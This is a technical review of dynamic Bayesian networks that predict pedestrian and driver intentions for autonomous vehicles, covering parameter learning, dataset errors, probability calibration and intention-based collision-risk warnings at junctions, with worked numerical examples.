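At a crossing with traffic lights, a pedestrian who has seen the car may still cross because the pedestrian signal is green and the car is expected to wait. Kooij and colleagues suggest adding the signal as an observed variable. Hashimoto and colleagues developed a dynamic Bayesian network for pedestrians at signalised crossings. According to Pool and colleagues, the network assumes that pedestrians move at a constant velocity, and its other parameters are estimated by maximum likelihood.

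Roth and colleagues also modelled the driver of the approaching car. Their network has one set of variables for the pedestrian and a matching set for the driver, who may or may not have seen the pedestrian. Both sets share the variable for a collision course. When someone changed their motion in the 93 recorded encounters, the versions with context predicted paths 1.5 seconds ahead more accurately than those without. Otherwise, the versions were about equally accurate. This agrees with the 2014 results and extends the prediction horizon by half a second. The variables for the driver's attention are meant for cars driven by people, since an autonomous vehicle's software already records which pedestrians it has detected.

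### Looking is not the same as noticing

Kooij and colleagues counted a pedestrian as seeing the car whenever the head pointed within 45 degrees of the camera. They chose this threshold themselves and noted that studies of real people could improve it. A pedestrian can face a car while thinking about something else, or notice it from the corner of an eye. Such errors last because the variable H never changes back once a pedestrian counts as having seen the car. Someone who looked towards the car five seconds ago, but was watching a bus behind it, may still count as aware.

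A better head detector would not solve this. When Kooij and colleagues replaced the detector's output with hand-labelled head directions, the score for pedestrians who stopped improved from −0.33 to −0.12, but the score for those who saw the car and crossed in a non-critical situation fell from −0.53 to −1.08. At some moments the network misclassified their situation as critical and, because the labels made it clear that they had seen the car, predicted that they would stop.

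The most worrying result is in the last row of the table, which covers people who see a car and cross in front of it anyway, perhaps because they expect it to brake. Kooij and colleagues left these sequences out of the training data. With hand-labelled head directions the score was −3.67, so the network gave the true position about one thirty-fifth of the probability density that the version without context did. The researchers treated the low score as useful, since it could reveal unusual behaviour and prompt the vehicle to fall back on a simpler model. Until the vehicle detects the mismatch, however, the network predicts that a person walking into the vehicle's path will stop at the kerb.

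It is unknown how often this would happen in real traffic, because the experimenters decided which pedestrians looked and which stopped. The network therefore learned the link between awareness and stopping from staged behaviour. The recordings show that it can use such a link, but they do not measure how strong the link is on an ordinary street.

More recent studies have used the same clues on recordings of real encounters, mostly with neural networks. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) uses gaze, head direction, distance to the kerb and the vehicle's position, on two collections of urban scenes. It takes the clues about attention from written descriptions of the scenes, whereas a vehicle would have to extract them from its own sensor data. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban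 Environments* (2025) combines pedestrians' behaviour and location with the surroundings and the vehicle's motion, and its predictions improved with more clues. These results support the choice of clues, but the studies did not test the 2014 network or its rule for when people stop.

*Navigation under uncertainty* (2024) applies a switching system to traffic and lets the choice of motion depend on the simulated road user's current state, much as a pedestrian's choice depends on the distance to the kerb.

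### Pedestrians in groups

Every pedestrian in the 2014 recordings was alone. In a group, one person may watch the traffic while the others talk and follow. The network would infer that the followers have not seen the car and predict that they will walk into the road, although they will probably stop when their friend does. The opposite error is also possible if one person steps out and the others follow without looking.

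*Modeling the Behavior of Pedestrians in a Group at Signalized Intersections* describes a dynamic Bayesian network that combines group behaviour with information about the junction to predict the group's trajectories over the next few seconds. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) lists a network by Blaiotta that models walking and standing and adds social forces. In such models, each person's path bends as though nearby people were pushing or pulling on it. These forces can keep simulated pedestrians from walking through one another, but they do not by themselves represent one person relying on another's judgement of the traffic.

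To represent how pedestrians in a group influence one another, the model would have to make each pedestrian's decision to stop depend on what the others have seen or done. The number of combinations in a joint network would then grow exponentially with the size of the group, as it does with cars at a junction. Modelling a single decision for the whole group would take much less computation, but it would miss a child who runs ahead.

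## Where do the network's probabilities come from, and can they be trusted?

A dynamic Bayesian network has a structure, which is its variables and the arrows between them, and parameters, which are the numbers in its probability tables and equations of motion. Engineers normally fix the structure first, then get the parameters from some source. Kooij and colleagues, for example, took their pedestrian network's probabilities from staged crossings.

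Experts usually draw the structure. They often choose which driving situations to distinguish as well, so the results depend heavily on their skill, as Platho, Groß and Eggert (2013) point out in *Learning Driving Situations and Behavior Models from Data*. Software can search for a structure instead. Friedman, Murphy and Russell (2013), in *Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks*, a paper first presented in 1998, score each candidate by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity:

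score = log P(data | best parameters) − ½ × log N × number of parameters

Here N is the number of recorded steps from one slice to the next. Without the penalty, the search would keep adding arrows, because an extra arrow never makes the fit to the recorded data worse. With about 62,000 steps, each parameter has to raise the log probability of the data by at least 5.5 to be worth including.

Friedman and colleagues tried this on simulated motorway traffic. In one learned network, a hidden variable depended on the distance to the car in front and influenced lane position and forward speed. They interpreted it as the need to take avoiding action. With 1,500 training sequences and a related score, one hidden variable reduced the average prediction loss slightly, from 0.963 to 0.951 bits per time slice, but adding a second raised it to 0.989.

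### Learning a table by counting

Maximum-likelihood learning chooses the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. If the recording contains the value of every variable, these parameters are proportions, and the software can learn each table separately. For each combination of parent values, it divides the number of times the variable took a given value by the number of times that combination occurred.

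In this invented example, drivers are keeping lane and may begin a lane change in the next slice.

| Situation | Slices | Changes begun | Proportion | Adding 1 and 1 | Adding 0.1 and 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap free | 2,000 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| No gap | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Gap free, lorry braking ahead | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Never recorded | 0 | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.01 |

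The zero in the second row is dangerous. If the model rules out starting a lane change without a gap, the filter cannot recognise a driver who forces their way in, however far the car has moved over. The usual remedy is to add pseudo-counts, imaginary cases that represent what the engineer believed before seeing the data. (In statistical terms, they define a Dirichlet prior.)

Adding one case of each kind implies that drivers begin a lane change in half of all slices. The last column instead adds ten imaginary slices with a 1% rate of lane changes, which gives more sensible values where data are scarce.

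The slice counts also exaggerate how much data there is. At 10 Hz, 2,000 slices cover little more than three minutes of driving.

### When the recording contains no intentions

If the training data do not record road users' intentions, the network's probability tables cannot be learned by counting cases directly. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the tables by alternating between two steps. The expectation step uses the current parameters to calculate the probability of each manoeuvre in every time slice, by smoothing over the whole recording. The maximisation step adds up these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the tables from the totals.

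Suppose the first step gives these probabilities for four slices.

| Slice | Drift towards the line | Lane change | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | no | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | no | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The lane-change column adds up to 2.0 slices, of which 1.7 have drift, so the new probability of drift during a lane change is 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85. For lane keeping it is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15. The software then recalculates the probabilities with these values and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

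Each round of EM makes the recorded data more probable until the algorithm reaches a local maximum, which may not be the best solution overall. Also, nothing in the procedure forces the hidden variable to mean "lane change". If dividing drivers into fast and slow explains the measurements better, EM may find that division instead.

### Labelling with hindsight

Researchers can label a driver's intention from what happens later in the recording. Kılınç and colleagues label a lane change as intended for the last h seconds before the car crosses the line, so h determines when the labelled intention begins. If the car crosses at second 10, the labelled intention starts at second 8 with h = 2 and at second 4 with h = 6. If the driver decided at second 7, the first label starts one second late and the second starts three seconds early.

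The choice of label affects what the model learns. With a long horizon, many examples of "changing lane" show a car still driving straight. With the label of Li and colleagues, which covers only the half metre on either side of the line, nearly all show a car already crossing. A 70% probability of a lane change can therefore mean different things in two networks. *Learning Lane Change Behavior to Enable Situation Awareness for Automated Driving* investigates several labelling methods.

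With hindsight labels, researchers can check a prediction such as "the car will cross the line within four seconds" against a recording. This is a great advantage, because nobody can check what the driver intended.

### Learned drivers inside the network

A table is too coarse to describe how hard a driver brakes in every situation, and formulas with hand-set constants, like those in the junction network of Schulz and colleagues, take a lot of work to tune. A learned model can replace either one without changing the rest of the dynamic Bayesian network.

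In *Learning context sensitive behavior models from observations for predicting traffic situations*, Gindele, Brechtel and Dillmann (2013) learned such models from unlabelled traffic data. They used a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), which Gindele's later dissertation describes in detail. The method represents each driver's goal, route and actions with weighted particles and fits the behaviour models to those particles. The action model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. All cars share the same parameters, so every recorded driver contributes to the same estimates.

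Gindele tested the method in a simulator where people drove some cars and autonomous driving software drove others. The comparison model assumed constant speed and heading, with some noise. The table gives the root mean square error in position, in metres.

| Scene | Learned, 3 s ahead | Constant, 3 s ahead | Learned, 6 s ahead | Constant, 6 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car on a winding road | 0.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 14.9 |
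| Two cars at a junction | 1.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 14.2 |
| Three cars at a roundabout | 2.1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 14.4 |

The model had no information about right of way at the junction, but it learned from the cars' motion that a driver coming from the left stops for one coming from the right. However, the comparison model had no information about the road, and the improvement over it was largest for a single car with no other traffic. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the information about where the road goes.

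Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Driver Behavior Models from Urban Scenarios*, replaced their own hand-tuned driver formulas with a small neural network. It takes a driver's route and surroundings and returns a mean and a standard deviation for both acceleration and steering angle. They labelled each route afterwards from the path the car took, which removed the need for EM but assumes that drivers never change their minds about the route.

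Training minimises a loss that, for each of the two quantities, is

(measured − mean)² / (2 × standard deviation²) + log(standard deviation)

The loss is higher when the network is confident and wrong. If it predicts zero acceleration and the driver accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the loss is 10.9 when the predicted standard deviation is 0.2 and 0.5 when it is 1.

On simulated traffic, the neural model's position error was 0.24 metres after one second, compared with 0.47 for the hand-tuned formulas. After five seconds the errors were 3.2 and 4.0 metres, and beyond about 15 seconds the formulas were more accurate. Small errors in the neural model gradually move the simulated car into situations that the training data did not contain, whereas the formulas always steer it back towards the centre of its lane. The neural model was also more accurate on real traffic, but that test had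 only ten minutes of driving data. The larger, simulated test used drivers that were themselves controlled by a driver model, so it partly measures how well the neural model imitates the simulator.

Inside the dynamic Bayesian network, the neural model identified the correct route sooner in the one example that Schulz and colleagues show. It also failed in a new way. The software tries every possible route, including some that no driver took in the training data, and on one of these the simulated car drove through a red light. Schulz and colleagues suggest learning how likely each route is and discarding the very unlikely ones first.

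Ma, Villagra and Al-Ars also added a learned model to a predictor built on a dynamic Bayesian network, because a learned model can adapt to different driving styles better than fixed rules can.

### Errors in the recordings

Parameters learned from data inherit its errors. The NGSIM dataset of Californian motorway traffic, which Li and colleagues and Hao and colleagues used for their lane-change results, contains many. *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) calls it the de facto standard in traffic research, but notes that a growing minority of researchers had found unrealistic relationships in it.

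The trouble arises partly because software has to derive speed and acceleration from positions, which amplifies any noise, as *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) explains. At ten frames per second, a position error of 10 centimetres in a single frame changes the calculated speed by 1 metre per second and the acceleration by up to 20 metres per second squared. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) reports that in one 15-minute recording from US-101, more than 11% of the listed accelerations were beyond 3 metres per second squared in either direction. Real drivers do not brake and accelerate that sharply so often.

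Smoothing removes some of this noise but cannot repair every fault. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists negative speeds, negative gaps between cars and sudden jumps, including sideways jumps that can look like the start of a lane change. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) shows a car that received another car's identity just after changing lane. The paper also provides cleaner data, produced by tracking the vehicles again from the original videos. It is unknown how much the published lane-change scores would change with the new version.

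Gindele measured the effect of noise by training the junction model on recordings with different amounts of noise. The lowest level had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in position. Doubling the noise lowered the average log probability density of the outcome six seconds ahead from −3.7 to −4.9, so the typical density fell to about a third. At eight times the noise, the average was −15.9, although the model still learned that cars follow lanes.

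Newer recordings avoid some of these problems. For *The highD Dataset* (2018), a drone hovered beside German motorways and filmed sections about 420 metres long from above. Kılınç and colleagues used these recordings.

### Do stated probabilities match what happens?

A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy. If a planner slows down when the probability of a cut-in exceeds 30%, that probability must be well calibrated, and predicting the most likely manoeuvre correctly is not enough.

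The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The software sorts N predictions into groups by their stated probability, usually ten groups of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each group with how often the event happened:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average predictionₖ − observed frequencyₖ|

where nₖ is the number of predictions in group k. Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions average 0.10 and the event follows 5% of them, while the other 40 average 0.90 and the event follows 75% of them. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. A low value does not make a forecast useful, because a model that always states the overall frequency of lane changes has an ECE of zero and cannot tell one driver from another.

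Treating repeated evidence from successive frames as independent can make calibration much worse. Suppose 10% of drivers are about to change lane, and a slight drift is 1.5 times as likely for them as for the others. One report of drift raises the probability to 14%. Ten reports multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 and raise it to 87%. If all ten come from the same misjudged lane line, they contain no more information than the first, and the filter outputs 87% in situations where only 14% of drivers change lane.

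Usually the errors are only partly shared. If they follow a bell curve and every pair of frames has correlation r, then n frames contain as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, ten frames are worth 1.1. An engineer who knows the correlation can raise each frame's likelihood to the power 0.11 before multiplying, which brings the result in this example back to about 15%. Another option is to leave the filter as it is and correct its output afterwards.

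### A lane-change filter on German motorways

Kılınç and colleagues (August 2026) tested the accuracy, stability and calibration of a simple filter, the three-state hidden Markov model described earlier. The usual version receives 16 measurements per frame. Four are the target vehicle's forward and sideways speed and acceleration, and the other 12 are the distance and relative speed of six neighbours. Unless stated otherwise, the prediction horizon is four seconds and the filter uses the last 0.4 seconds of measurements.

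The filter needs P(measurements | intention), and Kılınç and colleagues obtained it in two ways. One is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the measurements for each intention as a weighted sum of three bell curves in 16 dimensions. The other uses gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees give the reverse probability, P(intention | measurements), so the software divides it by how common each intention was in the training set:

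P(measurements | intention) ∝ P(intention | measurements) / P(intention)

Suppose the trees give 0.6 for a left change, 0.3 for lane keeping and 0.1 for a right change, and these manoeuvres made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the training set. Dividing each probability by the manoeuvre's share of the training set gives the values the filter uses, which are 2.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Only their ratios matter, because the update step rescales the result.

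### When a neighbour disappears from view

The Gaussian mixture has an elegant way of dealing with missing measurements. It integrates them out, which means adding up the probability over every value they could have had:

P(known | intention) = ∫ P(known, missing | intention) d(missing)

Missing measurements are easy to handle with a Gaussian distribution, because the software just deletes their entries from the mean and the covariance. If the distance to the car behind is unavailable, for example, the filter uses the Gaussian over the remaining measurements. This is correct provided that the reason the data are missing is unrelated to the driver's intention.

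Boosted trees cannot do this, so the software has to fill the gaps. It can insert the values that stand for an empty road, but then the model cannot distinguish a hidden car from an absent one. It can also insert the average or keep the last value it received. Kılınç and colleagues trained the trees on data with artificial gaps. The table shows the balanced accuracy, in percent, when the neighbours' data are missing at different rates.

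| Method | None missing | 40% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, missing values integrated out | 89.8 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Mixture, target vehicle's motion only | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Trees, filled in as an empty road | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Trees, filled in with the average | 94.4 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
| Trees, last value kept | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

The crude method of keeping the last value did best. This is plausible if most gaps are short, since a neighbour's distance changes little in a second. The mixture became more accurate as more data went missing, which should not happen if a model describes its measurements correctly. Three bell curves evidently fit the 16 measurements badly, and deleting some of the measurements hid the problem. The trees lost almost no accuracy with 80% of the neighbours' data missing, so most of the evidence must come from the target vehicle's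 own motion.

### Accuracy, stability and speed

Kılınç and colleagues also compared their results with those published for TN2, a Transformer that other researchers had tested on highD. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, on test sets with as many lane-keeping cases as lane changes.

| Horizon | Filter with mixture | Filter with trees | TN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 95.1 | 99.5 | – |
| 2 s | 98.0 | 99.2 | – |
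| 3 s | 96.6 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 s | 91.7 | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| 5 s | 80.0 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
| 6 s | 80.6 | 89.2 | 83.9 |

The test sets probably contained different vehicles, so the differences from TN2 are approximate. In the main tests, each test moment for a lane change was a random frame from the last four seconds before it, so a four-second horizon meant an average of two seconds of warning.

A simple rule based on sideways speed was the least accurate method for horizons of three seconds or more. Boosted trees given a stack of recent frames, without a filter, were about as accurate as the filter with trees. But the filter changed its prediction in about a third fewer frames and was more likely to hold a correct prediction of a lane change for up to three seconds before the car crossed the line.

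On a laptop, training took less than two seconds and each prediction took at most 0.02 milliseconds, well within the 40 milliseconds between frames.

### Calibrated for which traffic?

Without correction, the ECE for the probability of a lane change was 0.093 with the mixture and 0.056 with the trees. The trees' error was larger than this average for predicted probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4, where lane changes happened much more often than predicted. Kılınç and colleagues corrected the probabilities with isotonic regression, which uses separate data to fit a step function from predicted to observed probability. The function never decreases, so a higher predicted probability can't become a lower corrected one. The ECE fell to 0.036 with the mixture and 0.022 with the trees, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

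Two other correction methods also helped, but the test is too small to rank the three. Each evaluation sample had about 480 moments. In a group of 48 with a true frequency of 50%, chance typically shifts the observed frequency by seven percentage points. The calibration tests used only 0.4 seconds of memory, so they do not show whether a longer memory would make the filter more overconfident.

The mix of test cases is a more serious limitation. Lane keeping, left changes and right changes each made up a third of the sample, a mix far from that of ordinary traffic. Suppose only 3% of moments come within four seconds before a lane change. In the balanced sample, a corrected probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, twice the odds of 2 to 1 in the sample as a whole. The same evidence on the road gives

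2 × 0.03 / 0.97 ≈ 0.06

as the odds, or a probability of about 6%.

The share of correct alarms would also fall, as in the earlier NGSIM example. The best filter misclassified 1.7% of the lane-keeping cases as lane changes and detected about 93% of the real changes, so about 99% of its alarms in the balanced sample were correct. If only 3% of the cases were lane changes, about 63% of its alarms would be correct.

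The study also does not test the filter on other roads. The highD recordings show German motorways in daylight and sunshine, and Kılınç and colleagues split them into training and test data by vehicle, so the same stretches of road may appear in both. Accuracy and calibration could be worse in rain, at night or in a country with different overtaking habits. The correction step can be refitted quickly without retraining the model, but an engineer would first have to record enough lane changes under the new conditions, in their natural proportion to ordinary driving.

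## How can the network warn of a dangerous situation?

To decide when to warn or brake, an ego vehicle has to turn the network's probabilities into a measure of danger. The usual method is to predict every road user's trajectory and check for collisions. An alternative is to compare what each driver intends to do with what the traffic rules require at that moment.

### Looking for collisions between trajectories

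The simplest measure is the time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speeds. When one car follows another, the TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a gap of 20 metres that shrinks by 10 metres per second gives a TTC of two seconds.

The assumption of constant speed often fails at junctions. Suppose a driver is 20 metres from a give-way line, travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. The car will stop at the line. A constant-speed forecast puts it in the junction after two seconds, so the system raises a false alarm if a car with right of way is due there at the same time.

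Many systems add uncertainty to the forecast. *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2024) describes a common design in which the software moves both vehicles along their paths at constant speed and places a bell curve around each predicted position. The overlap of the curves gives a collision probability for each future moment, and the software combines these probabilities into one risk value. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) adds the danger a driver would perceive. In a recorded junction scene, its risk value peaks when one car's zone of perceived risk overlaps most with the vehicles going straight on, and drops once the conflict is over. A few selected scenes like this are not enough to show how often the measure would raise a false alarm.

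Better motion models make the forecasts more realistic but increase the computation. For example, ten vehicles with ten possible trajectories each give 4,500 pairs of trajectories to check. Treating the vehicles as independent saves time but overestimates the risk.

### Intention and expectation

In *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety*, Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2013) use a dynamic Bayesian network to estimate whether a driver intends to stop and whether the driver should. They treat a mismatch between the two as the danger, which lets them measure it without predicting trajectories. They introduced the idea a year earlier in *Risk Assessment at Road Intersections*. The approach suits junctions because driver error causes 89% of the accidents there, according to accident statistics the group cites.

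For each vehicle, a time slice contains these variables.

| Group | Variable | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Expected manoeuvre | E: what the driver should do | go, stop |
| Intended manoeuvre | C: the course through the junction | one for each permitted route on the map |
| Intended manoeuvre | I: what the driver means to do | go, stop |
| Physical state | X: true position and heading | continuous |
| Physical state | V: true speed | continuous |
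| Measurements | Measured position, heading and speed | continuous |

"Go" means that the driver adapts only to the layout of the junction, for example by slowing down for a bend. "Stop" means that the driver also slows down enough to be able to stop. Only the measurements are observable. Each vehicle contributes these factors to each slice:

P(Eₜ | C, X and V of all vehicles in slice t−1) × P(Cₜ | Cₜ₋₁) × P(Iₜ | Iₜ₋₁, Eₜ) × P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁, Vₜ₋₁, Cₜ) × P(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₁, Cₜ, Iₜ) × P(measured position and heading | Xₜ) × P(measured speed | Vₜ)

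The joint distribution is the starting distribution multiplied by these factors for all vehicles and time slices. Other vehicles affect a driver only through E, which depends on the previous slice, so the arrows never form a cycle. The group's 2011 model had no time slices and needed an artificial observation to link intention with the rules.

The predicted position is halfway between a constant-speed forecast and the nearest point on the typical path for the course. To predict the speed, the software adjusts typical speed profiles to the speed limit, the bend and the driver's previous speed. A driver who always approaches junctions briskly therefore does not automatically appear to be ignoring the give-way line.

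### When should a driver stop?

French law requires a driver at a give-way line to yield and make sure there is no danger, but it does not define a safe gap. Lefèvre and colleagues therefore use statistical models of the gaps drivers accept. At a give-way line, the software compares arrival times and uses the shortest gap, as in the 2011 model. It assumes all vehicles keep their speed and measures each gap from the driver's arrival to that of a later vehicle with right of way.

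If the driver will arrive in three seconds and two cars with right of way will arrive in five and nine seconds, the shortest gap is two seconds. If 95% of drivers would refuse such a gap, the probability that this driver should stop is 0.95. At a stop sign, the probability is 1 until the car reaches the line, and the gap matters only after that.

This calculation ignores any vehicle with right of way that will arrive before the driver, even by half a second, although that vehicle may still be crossing when the driver enters.

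### Does the driver mean to comply?

The link between expectation and intention is a small table.

| Intention in the previous slice | What the driver should do now | Probability of intending to go |
|---|---|---|
| go | go | 0.9 |
| go | stop | 0.5 |
| stop | go | 0.5 |
| stop | stop | 0.1 |

Lefèvre and colleagues set these numbers by hand and say the compliance probability of 0.9 should ideally come from data. The numbers also depend on the slice length. The system ran at 10 Hz in the road tests, so in the model a driver who should stop but intends to go keeps that intention for only 0.2 seconds on average, unless the measurements support it.

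This makes the network discount old measurements quickly. If the measurements fit both intentions equally well, the probability that a driver who should stop intends to go settles at 1/6, or about 0.17. If every new measurement is 1.5 times as likely for a driver who intends to go, the probability rises to 0.29 and stays there. Discounting old measurements quickly keeps the network from counting the same sensor error many times, but it also prevents weak, steady evidence from building up.

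### From probability to warning

The risk that a vehicle poses is

P(driver intends to go and should stop | all measurements so far)

Exact calculation is not practical, so the software uses a particle filter, with 400 particles for two vehicles.

To continue the example, suppose the probability that the driver intended to go was 0.2 in the previous slice. The predict step gives

- intends to go and should stop: 0.95 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.171
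- intends to go and need not stop: 0.05 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.029

The car then fails to slow down, which is four times as likely if the driver means to go. The risk becomes

(4 × 0.171) / (4 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.43

A driver who keeps going is dangerous only if another road user is approaching, so the risk also depends on the gap. With a longer gap that only 10% of drivers would refuse, the same motion gives a risk of 0.03.

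The system issues a warning when any vehicle's risk exceeds 0.3, the value that Lefèvre and colleagues found best in an analysis of precision and recall. If the probabilities are well calibrated, this threshold suits a system in which missing a danger is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (0.7 / 0.3). An engineer could set a low threshold for a warning sound and a higher one for emergency braking, since needless hard braking is dangerous. Lefèvre and colleagues also suggest braking harder as the risk rises.

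The risk value is not the probability of a crash. A driver who runs a stop sign on an empty road poses a high risk by this definition, because drivers should always stop there. The network also cannot detect danger when everybody follows the rules, as when a car skids on ice. The two methods can work together. According to *A new integrated collision risk assessment methodology for autonomous vehicles* (Katrakazas, Quddus and Chen, 2019), Lefèvre's 2012 thesis checks for collisions only for vehicles that appear to break the rules or take too short a gap.

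The same network can compare the manoeuvres available to the ego vehicle. For each one, the software calculates the probability that at least one driver's intention would conflict with what that driver should do. The ego vehicle can then choose the manoeuvre with the lowest risk.

### The simulated collisions

Lefèvre and colleagues simulated 240 collisions at a crossroads with stop signs on the minor road. The driver at fault merged left or right, crossed the main road, or turned left across the path of an oncoming car. Such conflicts account for 70% of junction accidents in Europe. In some cases the driver ignored the stop sign, and in others stopped but pulled out too soon. Another 240 simulations contained the same manoeuvres without a violation.

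The network detected all 240 collisions and raised no false alarms. It gave at least two seconds of warning in 80% of the collisions, and the shortest warning was 0.6 seconds. On average, it detected drivers who ignored a stop sign one second earlier than those who stopped and then pulled out, because it could recognise the former by their speed as they approached. All the warnings shorter than 1.5 seconds were for left turns across oncoming traffic. No line on the road shows these drivers where to wait, so their behaviour varies more.

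The safe cases in the test were easy to distinguish from the collisions because the two cars always passed the crossing point at least three seconds apart. The test included no cases in between, such as a driver who pulls out with two seconds to spare. Real traffic has many of these, and they are where a warning system is most likely to make mistakes.

Even without this problem, a test on 240 safe cases could not rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At a junction with 5,000 safe encounters a day, that rate would mean about 60 false alarms a day.

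### Is two seconds enough?

Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2012), in *Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions*, tested an earlier version on 320 simulated collisions and calculated how many a timely response could have prevented. They assumed braking at 7 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.4 seconds for the system and a further 1.4 seconds for a human driver to react to a warning. (Their printed formula adds the driver's delay to automatic braking instead of to the warning, but the results show that this is a misprint.)

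| Response | Driver ignored the stop sign | Driver stopped, then pulled out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking by the car at fault | 88.4% | 98.2% |
| Warning to the driver at fault | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Automatic braking by the car with right of way | 75.2% | 30.3% |
| Warning to the driver with right of way | 20.7% | 3.0% |

The car at fault is usually slower, so it can stop sooner, but the ego vehicle can only brake itself. If the ego vehicle has right of way, the third row applies, and its braking prevents fewer than a third of the collisions with drivers who pull out too soon.

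These percentages are probably too low. Lefèvre and colleagues counted a collision as avoidable only if the car could stop before the moment when the crash would have happened. At 50 kilometres per hour, stopping takes 2.4 seconds, including the system's delay. But a braking car takes longer to reach the crossing point, so it needs only 1.4 seconds of warning to stop short of it. By this calculation, the two seconds in most of the 2013 simulations would be enough for an ego vehicle at that speed.

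The 2012 test could not measure false alarms, because Lefèvre and colleagues set the threshold to the lowest value that produced none on the test data. In the 2013 report, they do not say whether they chose the threshold of 0.3 on separate data.

### Tests with two connected cars

The road tests took place at a T-junction with a give-way line. Two passenger cars sent each other their position and speed by radio ten times a second. Six drivers took turns, and those in the car at fault were told to create situations they felt were dangerous. In all 90 dangerous runs, the warning came early enough for a driver to avoid the collision by braking. The 20 safe runs produced no false alarms, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%.

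These results look much better than the simulation's 3.0% and 54.3% for warnings, but the drivers with right of way were told not to exceed 40 kilometres per hour, while some simulated drivers were speeding. The real drivers were also ready to brake as soon as they heard the alarm. The tests do show that the software can run at 10 Hz on an ordinary computer with position errors of about two metres, but they involved only two vehicles, both of which were transmitting. In ordinary traffic, an ego vehicle would have to measure the other car with its own sensors, which may not detect it until late.

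### Extending the comparison to lane changes

The junction network does not detect dangerous sideways movements because it estimates each driver's course but has no variable for the course the driver should take. In the general framework of Lefèvre and colleagues, every intended variable has an expected counterpart, so an engineer could add an expected lane to the network, which already includes the expectation to stop. For example, a driver who means to move left while another car is alongside should stay in lane, and the mismatch between the intended and expected lanes would be the risk. The group planned to apply the method to motorways next.

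The comparison is less clear-cut on motorways, because the rules often allow more than one response. In one of the group's examples, a driver should either slow down or change lane when the vehicle ahead brakes. Both are safe, so the network should treat the driver as a hazard only if they do neither. The expected manoeuvre would then have to be a set of acceptable options instead of a single value.

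### Adding the risk of the road section

Katrakazas and colleagues keep the three layers (hidden situation, physical state and measurements) and add information about traffic on the whole road section. They reason that certain patterns of speed and traffic flow tend to precede crashes, so the ego vehicle should treat neighbouring vehicles as more likely to be dangerous when it encounters such a pattern.

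The new variable N states whether traffic on a section of 300 to 500 metres is safe or collision-prone. A second variable, R, states whether a particular vehicle is driving dangerously, and it has four values because each answer can occur in either kind of traffic. With K for a vehicle's motion and Z for its measurements, each vehicle contributes

P(Nₜ) × P(Rₜ | R and K of all vehicles in slice t−1, Nₜ) × P(Kₜ | Kₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁, Rₜ) × P(Zₜ | Kₜ)

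A separate classifier supplies N from roadside traffic counts. Katrakazas and colleagues trained one version on 7,800 near-collisions and 23,400 ordinary cases from a simulated stretch of the M62 motorway in England. It identified 77% of the near-collisions and wrongly flagged 22% of the ordinary cases.

The second factor comes from a formula that Katrakazas and colleagues wrote by hand. It adds up the vehicles whose TTC is too short, those that were dangerous in the previous slice and a term for the road section, then divides the total by three times the number of vehicles in view. A single dangerous car that is the only vehicle in view gets

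(1 + 1 + 0.77) / 3 ≈ 0.92

but with ten vehicles in view the same car gets 2.77 / 30 ≈ 0.09. Nine harmless cars do not make the tenth less dangerous, so this number is not a usable probability of danger.

The term for the road section is also too high. When the classifier flags a section, the model takes the average of the classifier's accuracy and recall, 0.77, as the probability that the section is collision-prone. Bayes' rule gives 0.54 for the M62 data, where a quarter of the cases were near-collisions. Such conditions are much rarer on a real road, and if they made up 1% of cases, the probability would be about 3%.

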